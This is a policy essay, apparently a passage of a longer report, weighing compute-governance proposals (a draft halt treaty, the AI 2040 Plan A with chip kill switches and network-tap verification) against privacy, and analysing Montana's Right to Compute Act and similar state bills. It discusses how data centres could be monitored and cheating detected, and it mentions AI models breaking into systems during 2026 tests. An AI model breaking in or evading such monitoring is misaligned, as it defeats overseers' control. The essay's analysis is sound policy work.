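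The part about technology is largely right, because attestation, which could prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, has no working version for the thousands of linked chips in a frontier training run. The claim that everyone would suffer needs qualifying. With a limit of 16 H100s, hardly any private owners would be inspected. But most people use AI through data centres, where their medical questions and unfinished work would run on chips that inspectors could physically reach. Inspectors might need only power readings and network traffic to tell inference from training, as Heim and colleagues suggest for cloud providers. Whether the treaty protected ordinary users would then depend on what the inspection rules forbade officials to collect.

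### Whether there would be decades to prepare

The paper proposing the treaty assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and infers that the cluster size requiring monitoring would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, the limit would be about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four, which is roughly the power of one of today's best gaming cards. According to the paper, only a "draconian" system could survive such a trend for more than a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. This is its main reason for restricting research.

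Some supporters of a halt think this leaves decades to find ways to avoid mass surveillance. Governments could slow research and chip development, and use the time to design hardware that blocks dangerous computing jobs without reporting on its owner. Phones and games consoles already run only software with an approved digital signature, without much hardship for their owners.

The numbers support this reply only if the limits on research work very well. A new gaming card would reach a 10^24 threshold in about 4 years if the threshold fell threefold a year, 11 years if research limits cut algorithmic progress to a quarter of that pace, and 23 years if they stopped it entirely. The estimate quoted earlier was that enough data-centre chips would have secure on-chip functions in five and a half to eight years. Private verification might therefore arrive in time at either of the slower rates,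 but would be too late if research continued as before.

New hardware also would not change the cards people already own. The falling threshold would reach today's best card in about five and a half years at the current pace, or 22 years at a quarter of that pace. Even if all new cards sold were verified, a government would still have to choose between tolerating the old ones, buying them back and searching for them.

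Supporters think governments could slow algorithmic research that much because states can stop large experiments and a treaty would create a stigma that keeps talented people away. The nuclear precedent only partly supports them. Authorities would certainly investigate someone who was building a laser system to enrich uranium, but the basic laser research that might one day make enrichment cheap remains legal. An algorithm is easier to put to use once discovered, since a published training method may require only a programmer and some chips. Many more people would also want to work on AI at home than on nuclear weapons.

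Progress may also come in jumps. The paper proposing the treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold. If research limits had slowed ordinary progress to a quarter of its present pace, one discovery of that size would shorten the 11 years by nearly four.

The proposal for signed software has a different weakness. People who dislike the restrictions on a phone can buy a computer that runs any software. A law that required approved software on every fast chip would remove that choice and give whoever approved the software power over all computing that needs such chips. The law would be much less intrusive if it exempted ordinary processors and covered only the most powerful chips. But that exemption would last only as long as ordinary processors were too weak to develop superintelligence, and keeping them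 too weak would again require limits on research.

The treaty proposal does not specify how anyone would monitor home computers if the research limits failed. Its drafters do not want such monitoring and present their plan as a way to avoid it. They also warn that the plan works best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or could largely automate AI research, controls must also cover inference and would have to be more invasive.

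They wrote that in 2025. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. AI is still some way from automating the whole research process, but its contribution weakens the assumption that at most tens of thousands of people can do the forbidden research. If a model that could contribute this much became available to download, a limit of 16 H100s would not stop people from running it on smaller machines, and the treaty's members would have to choose between extending controls to those machines and accepting a large gap in the ban.

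## The AI 2040 plan and the dispute over surveillance

The draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on the most advanced AI. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would let that work continue slowly and in public, but only in data centres that rival governments can inspect and switch off. The group announced the plan on 9 July as a recommendation, not a prediction. One reader told the group that letting the US and Chinese governments monitor all computing in real time was at least as frightening as superintelligence.

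In the argument that followed, people mixed up three worries. Governments might watch the people who own chips, they might watch everyone who uses AI through a data centre, or they might keep the plan's controls and drop its safeguards. The plan's defenders have a good answer to the first worry, a partial answer to the second and a weak one to the third.

### How the deal would control chips

In the scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, contributed some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors. He explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* and defends its hardware rules in Astral Codex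 Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Chip factories would register with the government, accept inspections and sell only to licensed customers.
- Buyers would also register and accept inspections, and they would need permission to resell.
- Data centres would have to register and prove that they are secure against cyberattack. Those that train AI would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and show that they run the code they claim to run.
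- The chips would eventually carry software with which either government could halt their work at any time. Cruder kill switches would serve until that software was ready.
- After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

The AI 2040 plan calls the shut-off arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction." Either country could cripple the other's AI but would have to expect the same in return.

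The two governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and the governments could trace most of the remaining chips through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of chips, which would then move to inspected data centres called whitesites. It assumes that each side hides the other 1.5 percent and uses it to build a dangerous AI in secret. It calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to succeed, so the deal is meant to achieve its purpose before then.

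Under the plan, 15,000 of every million H100-equivalents could stay hidden, so governments would have little reason to search private homes for a handful of chips. The plan is also meant to finish before better chips and algorithms make it possible to train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware. Alexander accepts that stopping such progress entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The draft treaty, by contrast, could last for decades and would rely on research limits to keep home computers harmless.

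However, the plan seems to restrict AI chips themselves more tightly than the treaty does. The treaty would let a laboratory keep eight H100s on its own premises without monitoring. Alexander mentions no exemption for small owners under Plan A, so the laboratory would presumably have to move its chips to a whitesite. Inspectors might never notice if it didn't.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

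Alexander distinguishes a rule's direct burden from the damage its enforcement can do. For example, the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches. He expects chip rules to work more like those for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and protect their stock. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people's freedom is unaffected. He thinks AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories.

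He guesses that the rules would make the chip industry more burdensome to work in than about 95 percent of American industries, up from about 50 percent now, and raise chip prices by a few percent. If the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year, as he says, that decline would offset a 5 percent increase in about seven weeks. But his guess seems to cover only the cost of compliance. The plan also caps how much compute AI companies may use, and scarcity could raise prices much more.

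The comparison works well for factories, distributors and data-centre companies. It is less reassuring about their customers, because a pharmacy must also enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. A medicine also reveals much less about its user than a computer does. Officials learn one fact about a person from a Xanax purchase, but with access to an AI data centre they might be able to read what millions of people have asked it.

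### Phones, laptops and the trigger for a cap

The plan would not require a licence for a phone or laptop. AI 2040 estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting so many machines, and is confident it could not do so secretly.

The estimate would shrink as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed would fall from 5–10 percent to about 0.1 percent in four years. AI 2040 proposes slowing algorithmic progress, partly for this reason. Even 0.1 percent would be millions of machines, so this danger comes from someone who can enlist a huge number of computers, and it gives governments little reason to inspect any particular computer.

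The plan would restrict consumer hardware if production of it seemed likely to reach about twice the present level. Governments could then cap production through tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both. Alexander says buyers would simply pay a tax.

Alexander suggests that governments might never need this step if AI did not cause an economic boom. But he writes that consumer computing power would double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, well before the scenario reaches 2040. If spending stayed constant and each dollar bought 1.3 times as much speed every year, as with data-centre chips, it would double even sooner, in less than three years. The trigger would come much later if it counted devices instead of computing power. Alexander's essay uses both measures, so a law based on the plan would have to choose one.

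Redesigned chips could be worse for owners than the tax, although Alexander presents them as the milder remedy because they would make the tax unnecessary. A tax makes a computer more expensive but leaves its owner free to run anything on it. A chip that blocks AI training has to detect it, which is the kind of control Doctorow expects to turn into spyware. Limiting the chip's memory or its connections to other chips would avoid that problem, but would also slow some games and scientific software.

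### Who could read what people ask an AI

The second worry, surveillance of AI users, is the subject of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique apparently by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn. To check that data centres keep the rules, the plan would attach network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. According to the critique, governments would have physical access to readable copies of people's exchanges with AI. Because the plan predicts that almost the whole economy will run on AI, this would expose business advice, engineering work and political strategy as well as private conversations.

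Alexander replies that people already live with a lot of monitoring. Banks know whom their customers pay, and the January 2026 export rule already makes chip sellers vet some of their buyers. AI companies also read conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT account that the company banned, and its leaders decided against it. Months later, in February 2026, the account's user killed eight people in Canada. Alexander argues that Plan A would end this monitoring of conversations because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, meaning that providers would not store users' prompts or the model's answers.

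By 1a3orn's account, however, that protection has a very low ceiling. The plan would let the world devote at most:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents to consumer AI with zero data retention;
- 100 million to a "probabilistic" version, which presumably means that providers keep a random sample;
- 100 billion to AI with no such protection.

If the world used all three allowances in full, about one chip in a million would have complete zero data retention. The first allowance is a fifteenth of the computing power Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2. If each copy of a large model needs three dozen chips, this allowance would support fewer than 3,000 copies worldwide. Each copy can serve many people at once, and smaller models need fewer chips, but 1a3orn is probably right that full privacy would be available mainly with weaker models.

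The share of chips may understate how many conversations stay private, because much of the third allowance would presumably run factories, robots and research rather than chats. Even so, the figures contradict any impression from Alexander's essay that zero data retention would be the norm for consumers. One of the plan's authors, replying to 1a3orn, did not dispute the figures but wrote that the plan "would still work OK" with a much larger share of private use.

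### Checking a data centre without reading everything

Governments could also use taps without being able to read what passes through them. The method depends on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to a long text. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps that calculate hashes of everything entering and leaving a data centre. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how an inspector could use them:

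1. The inspector receives the signed hashes, while the data centre's operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
3. The operator puts that data into a sealed computer system. Neither side has to take the system on trust, because its security rests on repeated computations and cross-checks. If the operator has altered any of the data, the hashes no longer match.
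4. The system checks the work and gives the inspector only an answer in a form agreed beforehand.

Random checks can catch substantial cheating without examining everyone's conversations. If an operator misdescribed 1 percent of its jobs, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misdescribed job (1 − 0.99^300). This works only if the operator cannot predict which jobs the inspector will choose and the inspector can recognise a false description.

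With such a system, Chinese inspectors could verify an American data centre without reading Americans' prompts. This addresses much of 1a3orn's objection about what taps reveal to a foreign government. The system does less to protect users from their own government, because the operator has to store the readable data until the period for challenges ends, which conflicts with zero data retention. A shorter period would reduce the danger, but while the data exists, a court can order the operator to hand it over and a thief can steal it.

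The monitoring equipment is also unfinished. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, writes that the basic technology exists in ordinary commercial hardware, and estimates that optical taps would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to a data centre's initial cost. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concluded on 1 December that the tools were not ready to deploy. Until they are, a treaty to pause training would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

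The state of the technology matters for privacy because governments might sign a deal in an emergency, before the sealed checking system works. They would then have to keep valuable data centres closed or accept a cruder system that exposes more information, and they would probably accept the cruder system.

### Losing the option to run a new model privately

People who distrust a data centre can now download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Under the plan, governments would not search for existing copies, but those copies would fall further behind the models in data centres every year.

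Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom and gives two reasons to accept it. First, companies may stop giving models away anyway, since the latest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train and a model in 2030 might cost $10 billion. Second, a developer cannot maintain safeguards on a model that anyone can alter. In place of open models, AI 2040 would require companies to publish their research so that others with similar computing power could build comparable systems. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Customers would have more companies to choose from, but this would not help someone who wanted to run a new model at home.

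One commenter on 1a3orn's critique thinks the loss is small, because only a few unusually privacy-conscious and technical people run their own models. 1a3orn replies that medium-sized companies can also run open-weight models on their own servers, and that start-ups use them to sell more private services. Being able to use AI privately also protects people who don't currently do so, as strong encryption does. If many people use private AI, using it does not look suspicious, and anyone who later needs it can switch to it.

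The commenter's better point is about what would happen without the plan. 1a3orn admits that governments would probably ban open-weight models for local use during a period of very rapid AI progress, even without the plan. The plan is therefore not uniquely bad for privacy in this respect, but the loss would still matter, and the plan would write it into an international agreement.

The author who replied to 1a3orn said the plan could also do without the open-weight ban. This is the most useful concession in the exchange because it would let people avoid monitored data centres. But when another commenter objected that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, the reply was that this would probably happen eventually, though defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst. Governments that had joined the deal for fear of such attacks would probably not accept that risk.

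### Whether governments already have these powers

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and once worked for the British government, objects that the plan treats concentrated power mainly as a problem of AI companies, although states have more often been responsible for the worst oppression. He argues that network taps and the power to shut down 90 percent of training compute would give a government the means of "deep repression and control". He says the verification system would catch a country that broke the deal but would not prevent officials from abusing the system itself.

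*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier and replies that the US government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to. A president can also commandeer an AI company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls. The response argues that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now.

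They are right that the government can already do a great deal. Alexander gives the recent example of its temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, which it lifted after Anthropic promised more safeguards. But having the legal power to demand information is different from having equipment in place that collects it. A company can challenge an order in court, as Apple did when the FBI wanted help with a locked iPhone, and trying to compel a company takes time and uses up political support. A commenter on 1a3orn's critique similarly argues that the government can compel an AI company to disclose recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but would have to lie to the company to read them without such a reason. With direct access to the hardware, the government would not need to ask the company for them.

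One author later agreed in the comments that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and called this a real downside for anyone who expects them to misuse it. This concession is more persuasive than the question in the formal reply about how the plan gives governments any additional power.

The argument about transparency also only partly succeeds. Under the plan, companies would publish their training code and research. Outsiders could then look for a model secretly trained to serve a president or a chief executive, which would be a real protection against concentrated power. Most of the training data would go into a database that AI systems could check but the public could not read. But none of this would show whether an intelligence agency had been reading users' conversations. To detect that, outsiders would need records of who had used the taps and what they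 had looked at, kept by a body independent of the agency.

Krier quotes an appendix in which the authors suggest that courts might act as a "backstop" if a regulator does a bad job. The idea is sensible, but it is tentative compared with their detailed plans for catching a country that cheats. Krier also doubts that the Chinese state would let its public see what regulators do and why. In their reply, the authors do not address this doubt, and they call most of the passage containing it "name-calling".

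### Controls that could outlast the safeguards

1a3orn calls zero data retention "completely detachable" from the rest of the plan and expects governments to drop it. The incentives support this prediction. If China hid a data centre, the United States would have a strong reason to find it, and the shut-off devices would give it a way to respond. If the US government read Americans' prompts, China would have no comparable reason to object, especially if it was reading its own citizens' prompts too. The two countries would therefore have reason to enforce the deal's AI limits on each other, but enforcement of its privacy rules would depend on each country's own courts, voters and press.

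Another commenter on 1a3orn's critique extends the argument to any plan that spreads power, saying that the governments carrying it out would always prefer a nearly identical plan that let them keep the power for themselves. The commenter asks why China would agree to Plan A rather than the same plan without zero data retention. The reply was that several governments sharing power, some of them democracies, would be much better than one global dictator. That is true, but two governments can keep each other in check abroad while each spies on its own people.

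Statements by the plan's own supporters show how easily a government could adopt some parts without others. Alexander warns that a less idealistic government could adopt the open-weight ban without the duty to publish research. A co-author wrote in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that total research transparency is not a "load bearing part of Plan A", and that looser versions would be consistent with it. Yet the same team relies on transparency to answer Krier's fear of repression. If the plan could work without total transparency, a government could omit that requirement and still say it was carrying out the plan.

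The controls could also expand to cover what researchers say. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader wanted to limit access to advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make it a crime to pass the research on. An author answered that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and that restricting speech is generally bad. But he was open to it if there were enough political support and someone found a way to limit the harm.

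The plan also does not specify how governments would settle disputes about new restrictions. In its scenario for 2031, American regulators want to ban a promising training method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees. 1a3orn objects that countries normally sign agreements to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. A company or university that had invested in the method would face a decision made without a clear standard and would have no obvious place to appeal it.

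AI 2040 defends its plan mainly by arguing that any government can become authoritarian, whatever its AI policy. It argues that surveillance would be worse if the AI race continued, because a few companies, or a government that took control of them, would secretly control the most powerful AI. The only alternative it considers clearly less worrying for surveillance is Plan S, a much longer halt.

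Whether that comparison favours Plan A depends on how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive and how much power it would give its owners. If it would otherwise arrive around 2030, as in the scenario, refusing to build the taps and switches would leave people exposed to something at least as dangerous. Krier questions the assumption that such an AI would inevitably try to take over, so from his point of view the plan would definitely expand state power to prevent a disaster that is only speculative. Alexander answers that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan until the danger is obvious. Waiting reduces the risk of acting for no reason, but legislators in an emergency would have less time to write safeguards and more reason to leave them out.

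Two of the authors, Dean and Larsen (2026), have since proposed a less intrusive measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would log what they use their chips for and publish the totals, and governments could then slow AI by limiting the share spent on making models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen think that companies under pressure could cheat the basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. The sample log for the basic version contains account identifiers and the amount of text processed, but not the text itself.

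## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the laws modelled on it

The AI 2040 plan proposes controls and safeguards together, so a government could adopt the controls and drop the safeguards. Montana has tried putting a safeguard in place first. In April 2025 it became the first US state to enact a "right to compute", which makes it harder for state and local governments to restrict otherwise lawful computing.

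The bill's sponsor was Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator who had already won passage of a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves. One of the institute's directors said the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills that had appeared in state legislatures the year before, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

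### What the Act protects

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) starts from two rights in the state constitution: the right to acquire, possess and protect property, and freedom of expression. The legislature found that these also "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. It defined these resources as anything digital or analogue that helps process, store or transmit information, which would include a slide rule as well as a phone or a data centre.

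Section 2-10-204 of the state code, reproduced in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), sets the Act's main test. Government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines an interest as compelling only if the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. "Government actions" include laws, permits, tests and administrative practices, and the Act covers cities and counties as well as the state.

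The Act lists four compelling interests:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from the physical infrastructure of data centres.

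The list is open-ended, so a court could accept other interests. It does not include catastrophic risk from AI, although the preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may seriously endanger public health and safety.

One clause could weaken the whole Act. The test applies to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read this clause as describing every restriction on computing, or as requiring the challenger to prove an infringement first. On the second reading, the Act would add little, because anyone who had proved an infringement would already have a constitutional claim. It is also unclear whether "citizens" includes companies.

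The Act creates one duty. The operator of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking account of a recognised standard, if the facility is controlled by an AI system that makes or substantially influences "consequential decisions". The duty is light, since the operator may write the policy after switching the system on, and the Act neither defines a consequential decision nor sets a penalty. The bill's original title called for shutdowns of AI-controlled infrastructure (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025), but legislators removed that requirement. *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (Lee and Castro, 2025) credits Montana with requiring that human operators be able to take over in an emergency, but the final text contains no such requirement.

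### How the burden of proof moves

American courts usually defer to legislatures on economic regulation. Under the rational basis test, a law stands if a legislator could reasonably have believed that it served some legitimate purpose, and the challenger has to rule out every such purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court conceded that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful but left that judgement to the legislature.

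Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to many rules that limit expression only as a side effect. Under this test, the government needs an important interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy because the government must prove that its interest is compelling and that the measure is narrowly tailored to it. Courts mostly reserve strict scrutiny for measures such as censorship based on what a speaker says.

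The test in Montana's Act has the same elements as strict scrutiny, though the Act does not use that term. *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*, Schmauch's announcement from the state's Senate Republicans, calls the test "the highest legal standard". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof".

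Suppose a Montana city required a permit to run more than four graphics cards at home, citing fire risk. Under the rational basis test, the city would need no evidence, and an owner would have to persuade a judge that nobody could reasonably connect the cards with fires. Under the Act, once the owner showed that the permit restricted lawful computing, the city would have to produce evidence of the danger and explain why its ordinary electrical code was not enough.

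### Bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model laws for state legislators, adopted its own version of Montana's act in August 2025. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* keeps Montana's test and list of interests almost word for word but leaves out the infrastructure duty. Legislators in five other states have proposed similar measures, none of which had become law by August 2026. The table gives each bill's sponsors, mostly as Barkley and Chinault list them in *Right to Compute Explained*, and its outcome.

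| Bill | Sponsors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Keith Ammon, Bob Lynn, Lex Berezhny | House killed it in January 2026 |
| Idaho SB 1067 | A Senate committee | Stalled in committee in 2025 |
| Ohio HB 392 | Tex Fischer, Steve Demetriou | Committee approved an amended version in June 2026; no House vote by August |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | Brandon Guffey, Tommy Pope, Melissa Oremus | Apparently lapsed in committee at the end of the 2026 session |
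| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Ammon and four others | Passed the House in March 2026; the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Virginia HB 1521 | Delegate Williams | Committee put it off to the next session in February 2026 |

New Hampshire's amendment was the most sweeping, providing that individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no exceptions. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). Ammon then introduced an ordinary bill in Montana's language. New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that the bill added the state constitution's right to privacy to the rights of property and expression. That addition would matter for a chip register or a duty to hand over usage records, since both threaten privacy more than ownership. A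 House committee voted 15 to 0 for the bill, but a Senate committee then voted 5 to 0 to send it for study, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

Idaho's bill would have barred state and local governments from disrupting the development, training or use of AI. According to Lee and Castro, it would also have recognised computation itself as protected speech. That goes well beyond the court decisions that treated source code as speech.

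The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026) would give owners the most help in court. It names strict scrutiny and requires the least restrictive means. Anyone whose rights a government body violated could sue to stop the violation and recover damages, plus legal fees if they substantially won. Montana's Act provides no remedy, so an owner there would need another legal basis to sue. The Virginia bill would also require a warrant for officials to compel anyone to disclose an encryption key. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) labels the bill dead, although the committee formally carried it over.

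The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is a near copy of Montana's law. Both cite an AI standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a typing error, whereas the Virginia bill cites ISO/IEC 42001. The South Carolina Association of Counties (2026) notes that bills that did not pass in 2026 have to start again.

The wording of Ohio's bill favours the legislature more than Montana's does. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exclude the General Assembly. It omits Montana's phrase about less restrictive means but still requires restrictions to be narrowly tailored. Its list of compelling interests adds the reliable operation of critical infrastructure and rules for how public employees use AI. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) dates the committee's approval to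 10 June 2026, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* shows no passage by the full House as of August.

Gizmodo's article *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also names South Dakota. But Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) lists five bills as of late April, none of them from South Dakota. The group opposes such limits on local power. No reported court decision appears to have applied Montana's test, so its ambiguities remain unresolved.

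### Why owners might need a separate right

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes these laws, makes the philosophical case for them in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Barkley argues that computers amplify human thought, as the abacus and the slide rule did, and that access to them increasingly determines who can take part in economic, civic and intellectual life. On this view, a law limiting computers restricts speech and inquiry even if it mentions neither, much as a limit on printing presses would.

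A right to compute would most help people whom existing rights protect poorly, although sceptics consider those rights sufficient. Free speech protects a researcher who publishes code, and the Fourth Amendment protects private files from unreasonable searches. Neither does much for a person whom the state orders to sell two of her six graphics cards, because the order involves no publication or search. She would probably have to argue that it violated her property rights, and courts usually judge limits on the use of property leniently.

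Its supporters also want the rule in place before anyone needs it. Barkley and Chinault argue that an explicit right gives courts and agencies a clear baseline when officials invoke safety "in the abstract". There is good reason to act early, because legislators who write compute rules after a disaster will be under pressure to leave safeguards out. With the right in place, officials could still act, but they would have to show why a narrower measure would fail.

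The word "demonstrably" suits harms that have already happened, such as fraud or fires, much better than a catastrophe that could happen only once. Someone who believes the first superintelligence could end human control will say that the demonstration would come too late. A court might accept expert forecasts and smaller incidents as proof, but the Act gives no guidance on how likely a disaster must be. People's opinion of the Montana test may therefore depend largely on whether they expect clear warning signs before an AI disaster.

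Barkley and Chinault imagine a family whose home server is too powerful to run without official approval, and say that the AI safety bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 moved in this direction. They concede that the bill's thresholds targeted only the largest developers. Their warning applies much better to a ban on particular AI abilities than to a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the computing threshold under such a ban would fall as algorithms improved.

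Supporters also make an economic argument. Thierer (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, credits light regulation for the fact that 18 of the 25 most valuable digital companies are American and only two are European. Differences in investment and market size could also explain much of that gap, and the comparison offers little evidence on whether these laws would help a person at home.

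### Data centres, AI companies and local voters

Montana's test is the same for a laptop and a campus of data centres. Large companies have the most to gain from challenging a rule and the most money for lawyers. Gizmodo reports that critics warn the laws could mainly benefit such companies, and the list of supporters is some evidence for this. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) is a letter of support from a trade association of leading internet businesses. In Ohio, the Chamber of Commerce testified in favour, and the only listed opposing witness came from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, according to the Ohio House of Representatives.

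In *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), the Reason Foundation supports the bill but asks legislators to narrow two of its exceptions. The foundation fears that the deepfake exception would let the state punish an AI company for what its users make, and that the nuisance exception would let hostile towns extract money from data centres after they are built. Both changes would help companies more than they would help people with computers at home.

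ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that the bill is not a "carveout" for AI companies, because it lets governments act against scams, illegal deepfakes and nuisances. That is true of the harms the bill lists, but a town worried about a data centre's demand for water or electricity would have to show that the demand amounted to a nuisance, or persuade a judge to recognise another compelling interest.

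Some of the movement's founders worry about big companies. Ammon told Pluribus News that three giant companies controlling AI would be "a dystopian future". If the aim is to protect individuals, a legislature could apply the strict test to small amounts of computing and a lighter one to large data centres, but none of these bills does so.

Critics also object on democratic grounds. Eric Gastfriend, director of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the idea "deeply out of touch" because polls show overwhelming support for some rules on AI. Every strong right sometimes blocks what a majority wants, so popularity alone cannot settle the matter. But constitutional rights usually have force because the constitution is hard to amend. Here the state legislature takes choices away from city and county voters by an ordinary vote, and it can later repeal or amend the law the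 same way.

### Congress and later legislatures

Montana's Act disclaims any effect on federal law, which would override it anyway. It would therefore give Montanans no defence against the Chip Security Act or the Sanders–Casar bill, which would be federal laws, or against a treaty such as the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would also take effect through the federal government.

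The Act does not firmly bind Montana's legislature either. Its definitions cover "any law" and every branch of state government, but an ordinary statute cannot normally stop a later legislature from repealing it or making an exception. If a later law conflicted with the Act, a court would usually follow the newer and more specific of the two. The Act also protects computing only for "lawful purposes", so a legislature could try to avoid it by making a type of computing illegal. A judge might resist that reading, because the Act would then protect only computing the state had not already banned.

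The Act's findings about the state constitution seem designed to give the right to compute a stronger legal basis. If Montana's supreme court agreed that the constitutional rights to property and expression include a right to compute, later legislators could not repeal it by an ordinary vote. But judges decide what the constitution means, and they need not accept the legislature's view. A constitutional amendment would settle the question, and New Hampshire attempted one with CACR 6. For now, Montana's Act in practice mainly constrains agencies, counties and cities, the same bodies that Ohio's bill names explicitly.

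### Three rules under the Montana test

A reporting requirement for large training runs, a register of gaming cards and a noise limit for a data centre would probably all survive the rational basis test if a Montana agency with the necessary powers adopted them.

A Montana agency might require developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The agency would first argue that the rule restricts nothing, because a developer that files a short report can still train whatever it likes. If a court treated the report as a condition on using computers, the agency would need to show a compelling interest. It could cite the danger of catastrophe, the Act's own preamble and the break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026. The rule would affect very few companies and require only a few facts from each, which would help to show that it is narrowly tailored. A developer could reply that Montana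 should instead read the reports that companies publish under California's law. The rule would probably survive if it required information that those reports leave out. A rule that made developers wait for approval before training would be much harder to defend, because it plainly restricts the use of computers.

A law requiring registration of every high-end gaming card would restrict ownership directly if it made owning an unregistered card an offence. Preventing an AI catastrophe might again count as a compelling interest, but the agency could hardly show that the register was necessary, because a single card could not come close to completing a run of 10^26 FLOP. Owners can pool their cards, but the agency could deal with that by requiring reports from whoever organises a large joint project. The register would therefore almost certainly fail the Act's test, unless the legislature enacted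 it as an exception to the Act.

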